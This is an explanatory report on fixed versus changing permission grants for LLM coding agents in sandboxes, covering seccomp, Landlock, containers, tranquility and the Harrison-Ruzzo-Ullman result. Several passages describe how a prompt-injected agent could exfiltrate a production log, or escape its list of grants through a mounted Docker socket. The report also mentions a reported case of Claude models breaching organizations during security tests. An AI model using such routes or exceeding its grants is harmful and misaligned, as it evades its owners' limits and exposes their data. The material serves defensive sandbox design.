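# Static and dynamic capability grants for software agents in sandboxes

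## Sandboxes, grants and the moments at which grants can change

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which someone can run a program they do not fully trust. It limits the files the program can read or write, the network addresses it can reach, the requests it can make to the operating system, and the passwords or keys it can use. Web browsers run web page code in sandboxes, phones run apps in them, and security analysts open suspected malware in them.

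Software agents are a more recent use of sandboxes. A software agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. A user states a task in ordinary language, and the model proposes a step, such as running a command or editing a file. The surrounding program carries out the step and returns the output to the model, which then proposes the next one. The model's context is the text that builds up during this process, including both instructions and command output. An agent session is one run with one context, from the first instruction until the program discards that context.

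Unlike most sandboxed programs, an agent does not follow steps written in advance. Its next command depends on what the last one returned, and some of that output may come from strangers. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) addresses indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a tool's output and the model follows them. A sandbox does not prevent this, but it limits what a misled agent can reach.

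A capability grant is permission for a sandboxed program to perform a kind of operation on a resource, such as writing to one directory. A static grant is set before the process, container or session starts and stays unchanged until it ends. A dynamic grant is one that a person or program adds, removes or alters during the run. Narrowing is a change during a run that only removes access, and widening is a change that adds access, even if it also removes other access.

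The principle of least privilege can justify both kinds of grant. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", but this does not specify how long a job lasts. If the job is the whole task, the owner can work out the set once and fix it, but if it is the current step, the set has to change as the steps do. Matt Bishop's textbook chapter *Design Principles* is closer to the second reading, since it says that a program that needs extra rights for one action should give them up as soon as the action is complete. The chapter also applies the principle to the kind of operation, so a program that only adds lines to a file should have the right to append but not to rewrite.

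### Three senses of "capability"

Unix systems traditionally let the administrator account, root, bypass every permission check. According to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*, Linux has since version 2.2 divided that power into units called capabilities, which can be switched on and off separately for each thread. One capability lets a program listen on network ports below 1024. Another, CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH, bypasses the permission checks on reading any file, so it is a poor way to let a program read a single log.

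In the older literature on computer security, a capability is a reference that also serves as proof of permission. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it as an "unforgeable ticket" for the object it names. The closest mechanism in everyday use is the file descriptor. When a program opens a file, the operating system checks the program's permission once and returns a descriptor that encodes the allowed access. The program then presents the descriptor each time it reads. A program can also pass an open descriptor to another program over a local socket, which lets the recipient use a file it might not have been allowed to open itself.

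In "capability grant", "capability" means permission in general rather than either of these technical meanings. The mechanism that enforces it may be a root privilege, a descriptor, a firewall rule or a setting in the agent's own software.

### What enforces a grant

On its own, a program can do little more than calculate and rearrange its own memory. To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Reading a log file, for instance, takes one call to open it by name and further calls to read from the resulting descriptor. Since nearly everything a program does to the outside world passes through these calls, they are the obvious place to check what it is allowed to do.

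A seccomp filter is a program that the Linux kernel runs to allow, deny or forward a process's system calls. It uses the Berkeley Packet Filter, a small instruction set that the kernel can run safely, to test each call and its arguments. The Linux manual's *seccomp(2)* explains that child processes inherit the filter and that it stays in place when a process replaces its program with another. The filter receives arguments only as raw numbers. For a file name, that number is a memory address, and the filter cannot read the text stored there, so it can block the opening of all files but not of one particular log file. It can instead forward the call to a separate program, which can look up the name and decide whether to allow the call.

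Landlock is a Linux mechanism that lets an unprivileged process restrict its own file, network and inter-process access. Unlike seccomp, it can restrict access to particular objects, such as the files in a directory. A process lists what it may still do, such as reading and writing beneath a source directory, and then applies the list to itself and any process it later starts. These processes cannot access a file outside the list, even if its ordinary permissions would let the user read it. A process can add Landlock and seccomp restrictions but cannot remove them.

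A container is a group of processes that share the host computer's kernel but have their own view of the system. On Linux, namespaces give the group its own file tree, process list and network interfaces, while control groups limit its use of memory and processor time. Container software usually adds a seccomp filter and removes some of root's privileges. A host directory appears inside the container only if the owner attaches it.

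A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, is a virtual machine cut down to a few simulated devices so that it starts quickly. It runs its own kernel, so a program inside makes system calls to that kernel rather than the host's. An attacker who takes over the inner kernel still has to find a flaw in the virtual machine software or the hardware to reach the host. Files and network traffic cross the boundary only through the simulated devices, so whoever configures those devices decides what the agent can reach.

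### An agent that needs a log

Xiang and colleagues give an example of the difficulty. A developer asks a coding agent to find out why a service is crashing and fix it. The initial policy allows the agent to read the source code and run the tests. While working, the agent finds that the crash happens only in production, the live system that customers use, and that the evidence is in `/var/log/myservice/error.log`, which it has no permission to read. The log's contents will also determine which other code files the agent needs to read, change or run, so it may need to request more permissions after reading the log.

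The hypothetical scenario comes from a position paper that treats policies at every layer but deliberately leaves sandboxing aside. It still applies to sandboxes, since blocking access to a file is about the simplest thing a sandbox does. A production log is also a good test because it may contain sensitive data, such as customer details or access tokens, as well as text that outsiders put there by sending requests to the service.

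### Process, container and session

Whether the agent's grants are static depends on the level at which one looks.

A seccomp filter or Landlock rule set lasts as long as the process it restricts. The process can still gain access to a file if another program passes it an open descriptor, because the kernel checked permission when that program opened the file.

The owner fixes some of a container's settings at creation, while others can change later. Docker, the most widely used container software, has no command for attaching another host directory to an existing container, but it lets an administrator connect a running container to another network. Some relevant settings are outside the container. If traffic passes through an external proxy that checks each destination against a list, editing that list changes what every process inside the container can reach.

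The agent session sits above both. The program that runs the agent typically starts a new process for each command and chooses the limits each time. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes how two coding agents handle this. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the sandbox confines the Bash command shell and everything it starts. The sandbox is off by default, and the user can inspect and change its state during a session. OpenAI's Codex has one setting for what the agent can access (read only, write within the workspace, or full access) and another for when it must ask for approval.

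The slides also include a warning against confusing the agent's own rules with limits on processes. A rule in Claude Code that forbids its file-reading tool from opening the user's keys does not stop a shell command from printing them; only the operating system's sandbox can do that.

A session can therefore gain access although no process in it ever does. Suppose the first command runs the tests under a set of grants G₁, which covers the source directory and a connection to a package server. That process finishes. The developer then approves access to the log, and the agent program starts a second command under G₂, which covers the log directory and no network. Each process has kept exactly the grants it began with. After n commands, the session as a whole has had the use of

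S = G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ

and this union can grow with every new command while each G stays fixed.

Even the union understates the change, because the context carries information from one command to the next. No single process had both permission to read the log and a network connection. But the text of the log is now in the model's context, and the agent can write part of it into a third command that runs under G₁, so the session combines the two permissions. A claim that an agent runs "with fixed permissions" is unclear unless it specifies the level at which they are fixed. For disclosure of data, the relevant level is the session.

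### Four policies

When deciding what happens if the agent needs the log, an owner can keep the grants fixed, allow only narrowing, allow widening under supervision, or replace the sandbox.

If the grants are fixed, the agent's attempt to read the log fails. The agent then works from the source and the tests, or it stops and reports what it lacks.

Under a narrow-only policy, the agent starts with the most access it will ever have and gives it up piece by piece. Bishop's chapter gives the conventional example of a mail server, which should give up its right to a message file once it has written the message to the delivery directory. Similarly, a debugging agent could read the log in an opening phase and drop that permission before it touched any code. This helps only if the owner thought of the log beforehand; otherwise, the result is the same as with fixed grants.

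Widening under supervision needs a supervisor, a trusted program outside the sandbox that approves or denies requests or performs operations for the sandboxed program. The supervisor might prompt the developer and then allow the next command to read the log, or it might read the log itself and return only the lines about the crash. It can also issue the permission as a lease, a grant that ends automatically after a set time.

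The access an agent can obtain in this way can differ from the access it has now. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever access a file, one has to check whether he is on the list of people with access, whether he can change that list, whether he can change who may change it, and so on. For an agent, the result of following all these steps is called the envelope, which is the most access the agent can be given during a run without its owner changing the policy. If the supervisor may approve reads anywhere under `/var/log`, the envelope includes every log there from the start of the run, even if the agent never asks to read them.

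Withdrawing a grant may leave an agent with residual access, which is what it can still do or disclose through open files, cached credentials or information it has read. For example, a lease on the log may expire after ten minutes, but the lines that the agent read remain in its context.

Replacement deals with this by ending the run. The owner starts a new sandbox from a known image, with newly reviewed grants and none of the old run's processes or context. The log permission is then static in the new run, and the review takes place between runs. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose a roughly similar design, in which a persistent agent keeps the user's profile and the system creates an ephemeral agent for each task and terminates it at the end. They argue that malicious instructions picked up during a task expire with the ephemeral agent.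 The separation is incomplete because results pass back to the persistent agent through a filter. The design also replaces agents between tasks, whereas the developer with the crashing service needs a replacement halfway through one.

### Tranquility, the older form of the distinction

Designers of military computer systems faced the same choice in the 1970s. The Bell-LaPadula model, developed in 1973 in response to US Air Force concerns about shared mainframes, gives every user and file a security level. A process may not read data above its level or write data to a lower one. These rules keep secrets from flowing to lower levels as long as the levels themselves don't change. If somebody can relabel a Top Secret file as Unclassified, anyone can then read it without breaking either rule.

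Tranquility properties restrict when security labels can change. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* defines strong tranquility as labels never changing during system operation, and weak tranquility as labels never changing in a way that violates a defined security policy. Young's *Tranquility and BLP* defines the strong form in much the same way, as no change of labels during the lifetime of the system.

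Anderson's reason for wanting the weak form is least privilege. A process can start at the lowest level even if its user holds a Top Secret clearance. The system raises the level when she opens a confidential email, but never above her clearance. Files that the process writes after the upgrade carry the higher label, and it can no longer write to files below that level. By contrast, an approval that lets a coding agent read a production log does not by itself restrict where the agent can write afterwards. The agent keeps its existing network access unless the supervisor removes it.

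The parallel between tranquility and grants is close but not exact. In the formal model, a state consists of the accesses currently in use, a table of permissions, the security levels, and a hierarchy of objects, and tranquility concerns only the levels. Under strong tranquility, a process can still open and close files and owners can still edit the permission table, so grants can still change.

McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, pointed out that tranquility was not part of Bell and LaPadula's published model, and that one of their own rules for the Multics operating system violated it. He thought this understandable, since a model that allowed no exceptions would be too confining to use. But he also used a hypothetical system, System Z, to show what can happen without a rule about changes to security levels. Whenever a user requests access to anything, System Z lowers every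 user and every file to the bottom level and grants the request. Nobody ever reads up or writes down, so every state passes the model's test, yet everyone can read everything. McLean concluded that a secure system needs a secure starting state and secure transitions between states. A supervisor that can widen an agent's access needs both, and checking the grants in force at any given moment covers only the first.

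## The case for fixing grants before the agent starts

McLean used System Z to argue that a secure system needs secure changes as well as a secure starting state. An owner who fixes every grant before the agent starts only has to get the starting state right, because the grants don't change afterward.

Fixing grants before the agent starts makes review simpler, because the list doesn't change during the run and a reviewer can read all of it beforehand. The agent also has no way to request more grants while it runs. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page may still mislead the model, but there is no supervisor whom the model could persuade to grant more access. If the task needs something that isn't on the list, the owner ends the run, revises the list and starts a new sandbox.

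For the crashing service, the first list of grants might cover the source directory, the test tools and a package server. The agent fails to open the production log and reports this in its final message, and the run ends. The developer can then decide whether an agent should see production data. If so, she starts a second sandbox that can read the log but has no network connection. The final message is still in effect a request for access, and an attacker could have influenced its wording. But she reads it when no run is waiting for an answer, and any new access goes to an agent with an empty context.

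In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) discuss the same choice for a browser agent. A user asks it to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for hosting code and tracking bugs. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which only requires reading it. One option is to erase the agent's context and work out the permissions again. They consider this secure, but the agent loses what it had learned. The other is to change the permissions while the context contains untrusted text from the issue page. They regard how to do this securely as an open problem.

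### Launching a container with fixed grants

When launching a container, for example, the owner sets the fixed list of grants by making six kinds of choice. The container software applies them before the agent runs its first command.

The first is the image, the file tree from which the container starts. It holds the programs and libraries the agent starts with. An owner who wants the same contents every time should name the image by its digest, a number computed from the contents, because a label such as "latest" may later point to a different image.

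Linux capabilities divide root's power into separate units. The cautious choice is to drop all of them and add back only those the task needs. An agent that edits code and runs tests usually needs none of them.

The third choice is a flag called no_new_privs. Some program files carry a mark that makes them run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's, which is how the `sudo` command gives an ordinary user root's powers. Once a process has set the flag, the kernel ignores these marks for that process and everything it starts, and no process can clear the flag. Without the flag, an agent running as an ordinary user might become root inside the container by exploiting a flaw in one of these programs.

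The fourth is the seccomp profile, a file that lists the system calls the container may make. The container software turns it into a seccomp filter.

Then the owner chooses the mounts, the host directories that appear inside the container, and makes each one read-only or writable. The debugging agent gets the source directory as a writable mount. The owner has not mounted `/var/log/myservice`, so that directory does not exist inside the container.

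Finally, the network rules can give the container no network, or a private network whose only exit is a proxy that checks each destination against a list.

The software applies grants in a different order from the one in which they were chosen. It attaches the mounts early, while it still has the privileges to, and installs the seccomp filter near the end, because the filter could otherwise block the remaining setup steps.

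A list of grants only a dozen lines long can still permit a lot. In *Sandlock*, a paper on a sandbox for agents on developers' computers, Wang and Zheng (2026) point out that an allowed network address may serve several purposes, including some that an attacker controls. They argue that useful rules often have to specify the kind of web request and the path as well as the host. Similarly, permission to write to a source directory can amount to permission to run code on the developer's computer, because the directory may contain scripts that the developer's own tools later run outside the sandbox.

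### What can change on a running container

Container software fixes some of these choices for the container's whole life and allows others to change. Docker's `update` command can change a running container's limits on processor time, memory, disk traffic and the number of processes, along with the rule for restarting the container when it exits. It cannot change the image, the capabilities, no_new_privs, the seccomp profile or the mounts. To change one of those, an administrator creates a new container.

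Kubernetes runs containers across many machines. Its smallest unit is the Pod, a group of one or more containers that share a network address and can share storage. According to the *Pods* page of the Kubernetes 1.37 documentation, an ordinary update to a running Pod can change only its containers' images, two time limits and some scheduling settings. The limit on how long the Pod may stay active can be set or shortened but not extended. Separate operations can resize processor and memory allowances or add an extra container for debugging, called an ephemeral container. Neither list includes security settings or storage volumes.

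| Part of the launch | Running Docker container | Running Kubernetes Pod |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Needs a new container | Can change in place |
| Linux capabilities | Needs a new container | Needs a new Pod |
| no_new_privs | Needs a new container | Needs a new Pod |
| Seccomp profile | Needs a new container | Needs a new Pod |
| Mounts | Needs a new container | Needs a new Pod |
| Network rules | Can change | Can change |
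| Processor and memory limits | Can change | Can change |

Kubernetes users usually write a template, and a controller creates Pods from it. When somebody edits the template, the controller replaces existing Pods with new ones instead of changing their settings. Defenders of static grants want a similar policy for agents, in which an agent whose needs change gets a new sandbox rather than an altered one.

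The network is the main exception. Docker's network connections and an external proxy's list can both change during a run, and Kubernetes keeps network policies in separate objects that apply to Pods already running. The container software doesn't freeze these settings, so an owner who wants static grants has to restrict who may edit them. The owner also has to restrict who may start extra processes, because Docker can start another command in a running container with more privileges than the existing processes have, and an ephemeral container added to a Pod joins that Pod's network.

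The agent cannot make any of these changes from inside unless the owner has given it a way to do so. Some owners mount Docker's control socket in a container so the program inside can build images. An agent with that socket can launch a second container with any mounts it chooses, including the host's whole disk. Credentials that let an agent create Pods are similarly dangerous. In either case, the agent's own grants stay fixed, but it can create new processes and choose their grants, so the owner can no longer tell what the agent can reach by reading its list of grants.

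### Can a right ever leak?

A formal argument for static grants concerns systems in which rights can change. The safety problem is to determine, from who holds which rights now and the rules for changing them, whether anyone can ever obtain a particular right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) named this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* and proved that no algorithm can solve it in general.

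Their model has a finite set of rights, such as read, write and own, along with subjects, typically processes, and objects, typically files. Every subject is also an object, since one process can have rights over another. An access matrix P has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and the cell P[s, o] holds the rights that subject s has to object o. The rights change only through commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if so, carries out a fixed sequence of steps with no loops. Each step adds a right to a cell, deletes a right from a cell, or creates or destroys a subject or an object.

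In one of their examples, a process called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives a second process, Joe, the right to execute one and read the other. Leaving out the empty columns for Sam and Joe themselves, the matrix is then:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Any process can create a file, which makes it the owner. An owner x can give another process y the right to read a file f:

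if own ∈ P[x, f], then P[y, f] becomes P[y, f] ∪ {read}

Similar commands cover writing and executing, and another set lets the owner take rights back.

A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell of the access matrix that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can lead to a leak of that right. Leaks need not be harmful, since a file's owner leaks "read" by sharing the file on purpose. To get a useful answer, Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting the subjects the owner trusts and then checking whether the remaining matrix is safe.

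Suppose Sam wants to know whether Joe could pass on access to Data. Deleting Sam leaves Data without an owner. A user can become an owner only by creating a new file, and every command that adds a right to an existing file requires that file's owner, so nobody can gain any right to Data. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) gives a smaller example. Alice owns a file, but the only command that grants "read" requires the person granting it to have "read" already. Nobody has "read" at the start, so nobody, including Alice, can ever get it.

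No such reasoning works for every set of commands. In the proof, the matrix imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the next subject, so the cells are in order. A right that a subject has to itself records the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position has a second right to itself, which records the machine's state. Each possible move has a command that imitates it, and when the machine runs past the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary machine will reach its final state, so none can determine safety for all protection systems. There is even a fixed set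 of commands for which no algorithm can tell the safe starting matrices from the unsafe ones.

An algorithm can decide safety in systems where every command performs just one step, because the shortest sequence that leads to a leak cannot exceed a length set by the numbers of rights, subjects and objects. The original proof ignored deletions, but a process can lose a right and then regain it, which counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. Tripunitara and Li found this mistake, and their corrected proof reaches the same result. But these systems are too limited to be of much use, since one command cannot both create a file and make somebody its owner.

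Safety is also decidable if commands can do several things but cannot create anything, although the computation is probably impractical for large systems. Bishop's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* cites a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published in the same year. Rights in that system spread only by fixed rules for taking and granting, and a program can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size.

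A sandbox with static grants is the easiest case to check. No command adds a right to the agent's row of the matrix, so a reviewer can check whether the agent can ever read the log by looking at one cell. Some forms of widening are also easy to check. If a supervisor can only approve items from a finite list, and neither it nor the agent can create new subjects or pass on the power to approve, a reviewer can find the envelope by adding the whole list to the agent's row. The theorem becomes a concern when an agent can start further agents or containers and hand rights to them under general rules. Even then, it rules out only a universal method, and proofs about particular systems remain possible. Harrison and colleagues wrote that the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems.

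The model also tracks rights, not information. Joe can read Data, copy the text into his own file and let anybody read the copy. Nobody else has gained the right to read Data, so Data is still safe by the definition, although its contents are no longer private. Similarly, an agent whose fixed list includes the production log and an open network connection can never gain another right, but it can send the log anywhere.

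### Splitting a task into stages

One remedy is to ensure that no list contains both. Sandlock, the system Wang and Zheng describe, can divide a task into stages and run each in its own sandbox. It applies fixed file and network rules through Landlock and seccomp, and it connects the stages with Unix pipes, which send one program's output to another's input.

In their example, the first stage may read the system's program directories and a private directory, `/opt/data`. It prints a file of secrets from that directory into the pipe. The second stage may read only the program directories, and it converts its input to capital letters. An attacker who took over the second program still could not open `/opt/data` and would have only the bytes that the first stage had sent.

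Stages are meant to break up what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to send the data out. Wang and Zheng note that a legitimate step often needs all three, so restricting a single sandbox does not help. With stages, untrusted content can be confined to a stage that has no network access.

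For the crashing service, stage one could read the production log and extract the lines about the crash, but would have no network access. Stage two would receive those lines and have access to the source directory and the package server, but could not open the log. Each stage has a static list of grants, although the task's needs change between stages.

This takes little time. In Wang and Zheng's tests on a workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and the same command took about 44 times as long to start in Docker as in Sandlock. All ten of their checks on what a sandboxed program could and could not do came out as the policy required. In one, a stage failed to read a private directory that a neighbouring stage could read. These are the developers' own tests of simple cases, and none involved an attacker trying to break out.

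Wang and Zheng state that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but does not check what passes through the pipe. If one of the extracted lines contains an access token, stage two receives the token and can send it over its network connection. If an outsider has put instructions in the log by sending the service a specially written request, those instructions can reach the agent that edits the code. The developer could reduce both risks by allowing only a file name and a line number through, but she would have to write that check herself. She also has to divide the task correctly, because Sandlock enforces whatever separation she specifies, even if it leaves the log and the network in the same stage.

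The separation also fails if one agent session launches both stages and reads their output, because its context then combines what the processes keep apart. Wang and Zheng's intended design avoids this with what they call the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model reads the untrusted content and another has the sensitive permissions. Sandlock can then enforce the boundary between the two models' processes.

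### Lists that grow and mistakes that last

A common objection to static grants is that a fixed list tends to become the union of everything the program might ever need. If Nᵢ is the access that step i requires, a single list for k steps has to contain

N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ

and at each step the agent also holds everything in the union that the step does not need. In the debugging task, only the installation step needs the package server and only one other step needs the log, but a single list gives the agent both throughout.

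*POSTER* (Rossi, Beretta and colleagues, 2025), a short conference paper on system call filters, describes how ordinary software keeps permissions it no longer needs. Most programs that use seccomp install one filter, often at startup, and never change it. A web server may need certain calls only while it initialises, but the filter has to allow them for as long as the server runs. The extra calls matter because rarely used parts of the kernel tend to have more bugs.

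Rossi and colleagues switch filters as a program moves from one phase to the next. On three web servers, this reduced throughput by 2 to 12 percent compared with an ordinary seccomp filter, and an administrator had to load the monitoring programs into the kernel. The method also needs a developer to name the functions that mark a change of phase, and test runs to find which system calls each phase makes. An agent has no fixed phases, because the model composes its commands as it goes.

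Defenders of static grants can reply that each list of grants should cover one stage of one task, not everything the agent does. An owner who reuses one list for every task will add an entry whenever a task fails for lack of access, and will seldom have a reason to remove one. A list written for a single stage doesn't grow this way, but someone has to know the stages beforehand. Researchers have studied how far that is possible by measuring task-specific permission sets.

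Wang and Zheng doubt that grants can always be fixed before the agent starts. They argue that an agent's behaviour "is generated, not known in advance", so a purely static policy must be set before the relevant facts exist. Their example is a step that installs packages, which needs the network and permission to write to the package directory, followed by a test run that should have neither. Two static lists are enough if the agent runs these as separate commands, but no fixed list suits a single script that does both. In that case, they would have Sandlock remove network access when the tests begin.

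The other main objection is that a mistake in a fixed list stays there, because nobody revisits the list during the run. When the owner uses a template, each new sandbox starts with the same mistake, and correcting the template does not repair the sandboxes already running, as the Kubernetes rules show. In the case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a configuration error had left internet access open in some of its cybersecurity evaluations. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the earliest incident dated from April but that the company found it only in July.

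This kind of mistake can survive a careful review because the reviewer reads the intended list, while the sandbox enforces the actual one. The remedy is to test the sandbox from inside before the agent starts, confirming that attempts to open a forbidden file and connect to a forbidden address both fail. Static grants make this test more informative. If the settings really are fixed, the result holds until the run ends, whereas a supervisor that can widen access could make it out of date a minute later. The network rules need a further check because an administrator may be able to edit them while the agent is running.

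## The case for grants that can only shrink

Narrowing addresses one weakness of a fixed list, which is that permissions stay in force after their last use. Many programs need most of their access early. A web server reads its configuration, opens a network port and starts its worker processes just after launch, then answers requests for weeks and needs much less access to do so. A narrow-only policy fits this pattern because it lets access fall during the run but never rise.

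This policy keeps the main advantage of static grants. Let L₁ be the access that the owner approves at the start, and let L₂, L₃ and so on be the limits that somebody adds later. After t sets of limits, the program can use only what all of them allow:

Aₜ = L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₜ

Aₜ can never include anything outside L₁, so a reviewer who has approved the starting list has approved every later state too. If a shrink-only grant were modeled in the access matrix that Harrison and colleagues used, commands could delete rights but never add them, so no right could leak.

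It also matters much less who asks for a change. If an attacker tricks an agent into giving up its network access, the task may fail, but the attacker gains no new access. Linux therefore lets ordinary processes restrict themselves without an administrator's approval. But a restriction can cause a more powerful program to malfunction. The Linux manual describes a seccomp filter that makes a request to give up root's identity appear to succeed without doing anything. A program marked to run as root would then keep powers it should have dropped. To prevent this, the kernel accepts a filter from an ordinary process only if the process has set no_new_privs, which makes the kernel ignore the mark to run as root.

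### Restrictions that a process cannot undo

*SysXCHG* (Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis, 2023) describes how seccomp filters form a stack. A process can add filters while it runs, unless an earlier one blocks the calls for doing so, but each filter stays in place until the process ends. For each system call, the kernel applies the most restrictive result that any filter in the stack gives. Suppose one filter blocks execve, the system call a process uses to replace its program with another. An attacker who takes over the process can install a second filter that allows execve, but the first one still blocks it.

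The ranking of results also limits supervisors. A denial counts as more restrictive than forwarding the call, so a supervisor cannot approve a call that another filter denies.

A new filter normally covers only the thread that installs it and any threads or processes it starts afterwards. A program with several threads must have the kernel apply the filter to all of them. Other processes already running in the sandbox keep their old limits.

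Landlock uses layers in a similar way. Each rule set that a process applies to itself becomes a layer, and the kernel permits an action only if every layer permits it. For example, a debugging program's first layer might allow it to read the source directory and the production log, and its second layer might list only the source directory. The program can then no longer open the log, and adding a third layer that lists the log doesn't restore access. Linux allows at most 16 layers, so a long-running program cannot add one for every command. Some developers have proposed letting Landlock rules be edited after a process has applied them, which would remove the guarantee that a process's access can only shrink.

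OpenBSD, another Unix-like system, has two system calls that programs use to restrict themselves. A program gives `pledge` a list of promises, each of which covers a group of operations, such as reading files or using the internet. Later calls can drop promises but not restore them, and the kernel normally ends a process that attempts anything else. The other call, `unveil`, controls which files are visible. The first call to it hides the whole file system except for one named path. Each later call can reveal another path, so the visible part of the file system can grow until the program locks the list.

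`pledge` also has a gap that matters for agents. If a program keeps the promise that lets it start other programs, those programs run without `pledge` restrictions unless the first program specified promises for them in advance. A shell could therefore give up its network access and then start a program that has it.

FreeBSD's Capsicum is built on file descriptors, which are capabilities in the older sense of the word. A process opens what it needs and then enters capability mode, which neither it nor its children can leave. It can no longer open a file by its full path or connect to a network address, so it must use the descriptors it holds. It can remove rights from a descriptor, such as the right to write, but cannot add any. A log analyser could open the production log for reading and then enter capability mode, after which it could not open unrelated files. However, a helper outside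 can still pass in new descriptors, as Capsicum's designers intended, so capability mode alone does not guarantee that access only shrinks.

### Finding the calls a server stops needing

These mechanisms make a reduction permanent, but someone still has to know what the program will not need again. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction*, worked this out for servers by analysing source code. They divided a server's life into a start-up phase and a serving phase, found the system calls that serving code can reach, and blocked the rest when serving began. They assumed an attacker who can exploit a flaw in the server to run arbitrary code.

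The analysis starts with a call graph, a map of which functions in a program can call which others. Calls through pointers, variables that hold a function's address, are hard to map because the target can depend on what happened earlier in the run. A standard method, points-to analysis, estimates the possible targets but includes too many. For one such call in the Apache web server, it listed 136 targets, but Ghavamnia and colleagues checked by hand and found that only seven were possible. Even one false target can make a dangerous system call look necessary.

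They removed false targets in two ways. First they discarded functions whose arguments had the wrong type for the call, which cut the number of links in the graph for Nginx, another web server, by 70 percent. Then they discarded any function whose address no reachable code stores. In the unpruned graph, Apache's serving code could call a logging function that uses execve, so execve would have had to stay available while Apache served requests. No reachable code stored that function's address, so the second step removed the false link.

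The tool traces the remaining functions through the C library to the system calls they make. A developer has to name the function where serving begins. In Apache, this is the function that each new worker process runs, and in the in-memory database Memcached, it is the loop that handles client requests. The developer also adds the code that installs the seccomp filter at that point. If the server no longer needs the system calls that install filters, the filter blocks those too.

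Ghavamnia and colleagues tested six servers on a version of Linux with 333 system calls. The servers were Apache, Nginx, Memcached, the web server Lighttpd, the domain name server Bind and the in-memory database Redis. For comparison, they built a filter that stays the same for the whole run and blocks the calls the server's libraries never need.

| Server | Calls allowed by the whole-run filter | Calls needed from start-up | Calls allowed while serving | Analysis time in minutes |
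|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 104 | 104 | 97 | 83 |
| Apache | 105 | 94 | 79 | 17 |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 95 | 76 | 3 |
| Bind | 127 | 99 | 85 | 562 |
| Memcached | 99 | 99 | 84 | 3 |
| Redis | 90 | 90 | 82 | 23 |

The change of phase accounts for only part of the reduction. The number of calls that Bind's filter allows falls from 127 to 85. Of the 42 calls removed, 28 are already gone at start-up because the analysis is more precise, and the other 14 become unnecessary once start-up has finished. For Apache, the change of phase accounts for 15 of the 26 calls removed.

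The count is also a poor measure of how much an attacker loses. Ghavamnia and colleagues chose 17 system calls that are common in attack code and checked each one on each server, 102 combinations in all. The serving filters blocked the call in 53 of these, compared with 35 for the whole-run filters. Nginx lost only seven calls, but they included execve and clone, which creates new processes.

Losing execve matters because attackers who take over a server usually want to start a shell or another ready-made program. Without it, they have to do everything with code they load into the server's process. For instance, instead of running `cat` to read a file, an attacker has to supply code that opens the file, reads it and sends the contents over an existing connection.

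To measure the effect, Ghavamnia and colleagues collected 567 samples of shellcode, the short programs that attackers run inside a hijacked process. They generated 1,726 variants by swapping system calls for equivalent ones, and counted a variant as blocked if it needed any call the filter denied. On Nginx, the share of blocked variants rose from 53 to 72 percent. Among variants meant to run a command, it rose from 54 to 83 percent, so removing seven calls made a large difference. On Bind and Memcached, the whole-run filter had already blocked execve, and the overall gain was only about five percentage points.

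Blocking a system call also prevents an attacker from using it to reach faulty kernel code. The serving filters neutralised 53 known kernel vulnerabilities on at least one server. The whole-run filters could not neutralise 13 of those on some or all of the servers. Eleven of the 13 depend on execve or a closely related call. For ten of these, the whole-run filters already protected two servers and the serving filters protected four, so the serving filters often extended existing protection to more servers.

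An attacker can still do a lot after the grant shrinks. None of the filters could block the call that changes memory permissions, because every server needs it. Servers also still open and write files. If the file permissions allow it, an attacker can write a script into the directory of a scheduling service, which then runs the script outside the restricted process.

### Later systems, some of which restore access

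The 2020 method needs source code and a developer to put the boundary in the right place. *SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) removes both requirements by working from compiled programs. The tool finds all the loops in a server, observes the server as it runs, and picks the outermost loop in which each thread spends the most time. It then adds code that installs a seccomp filter just before that loop.

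Handling every thread separately closes a loophole. Memcached has six extra threads or groups of threads with their own loops, for jobs such as managing memory. If only the thread that serves clients had a filter, an attacker who took it over could tamper with data used by an unrestricted thread to make that thread perform the blocked call.

SysPart works without source code, which makes its call graph less precise. It allowed 8.33 percent more system calls on average than the 2020 tool, and it could not remove execve from Apache or Nginx. Judging by the shellcode results, this is a larger loss of protection than the 8.33 percent figure suggests.

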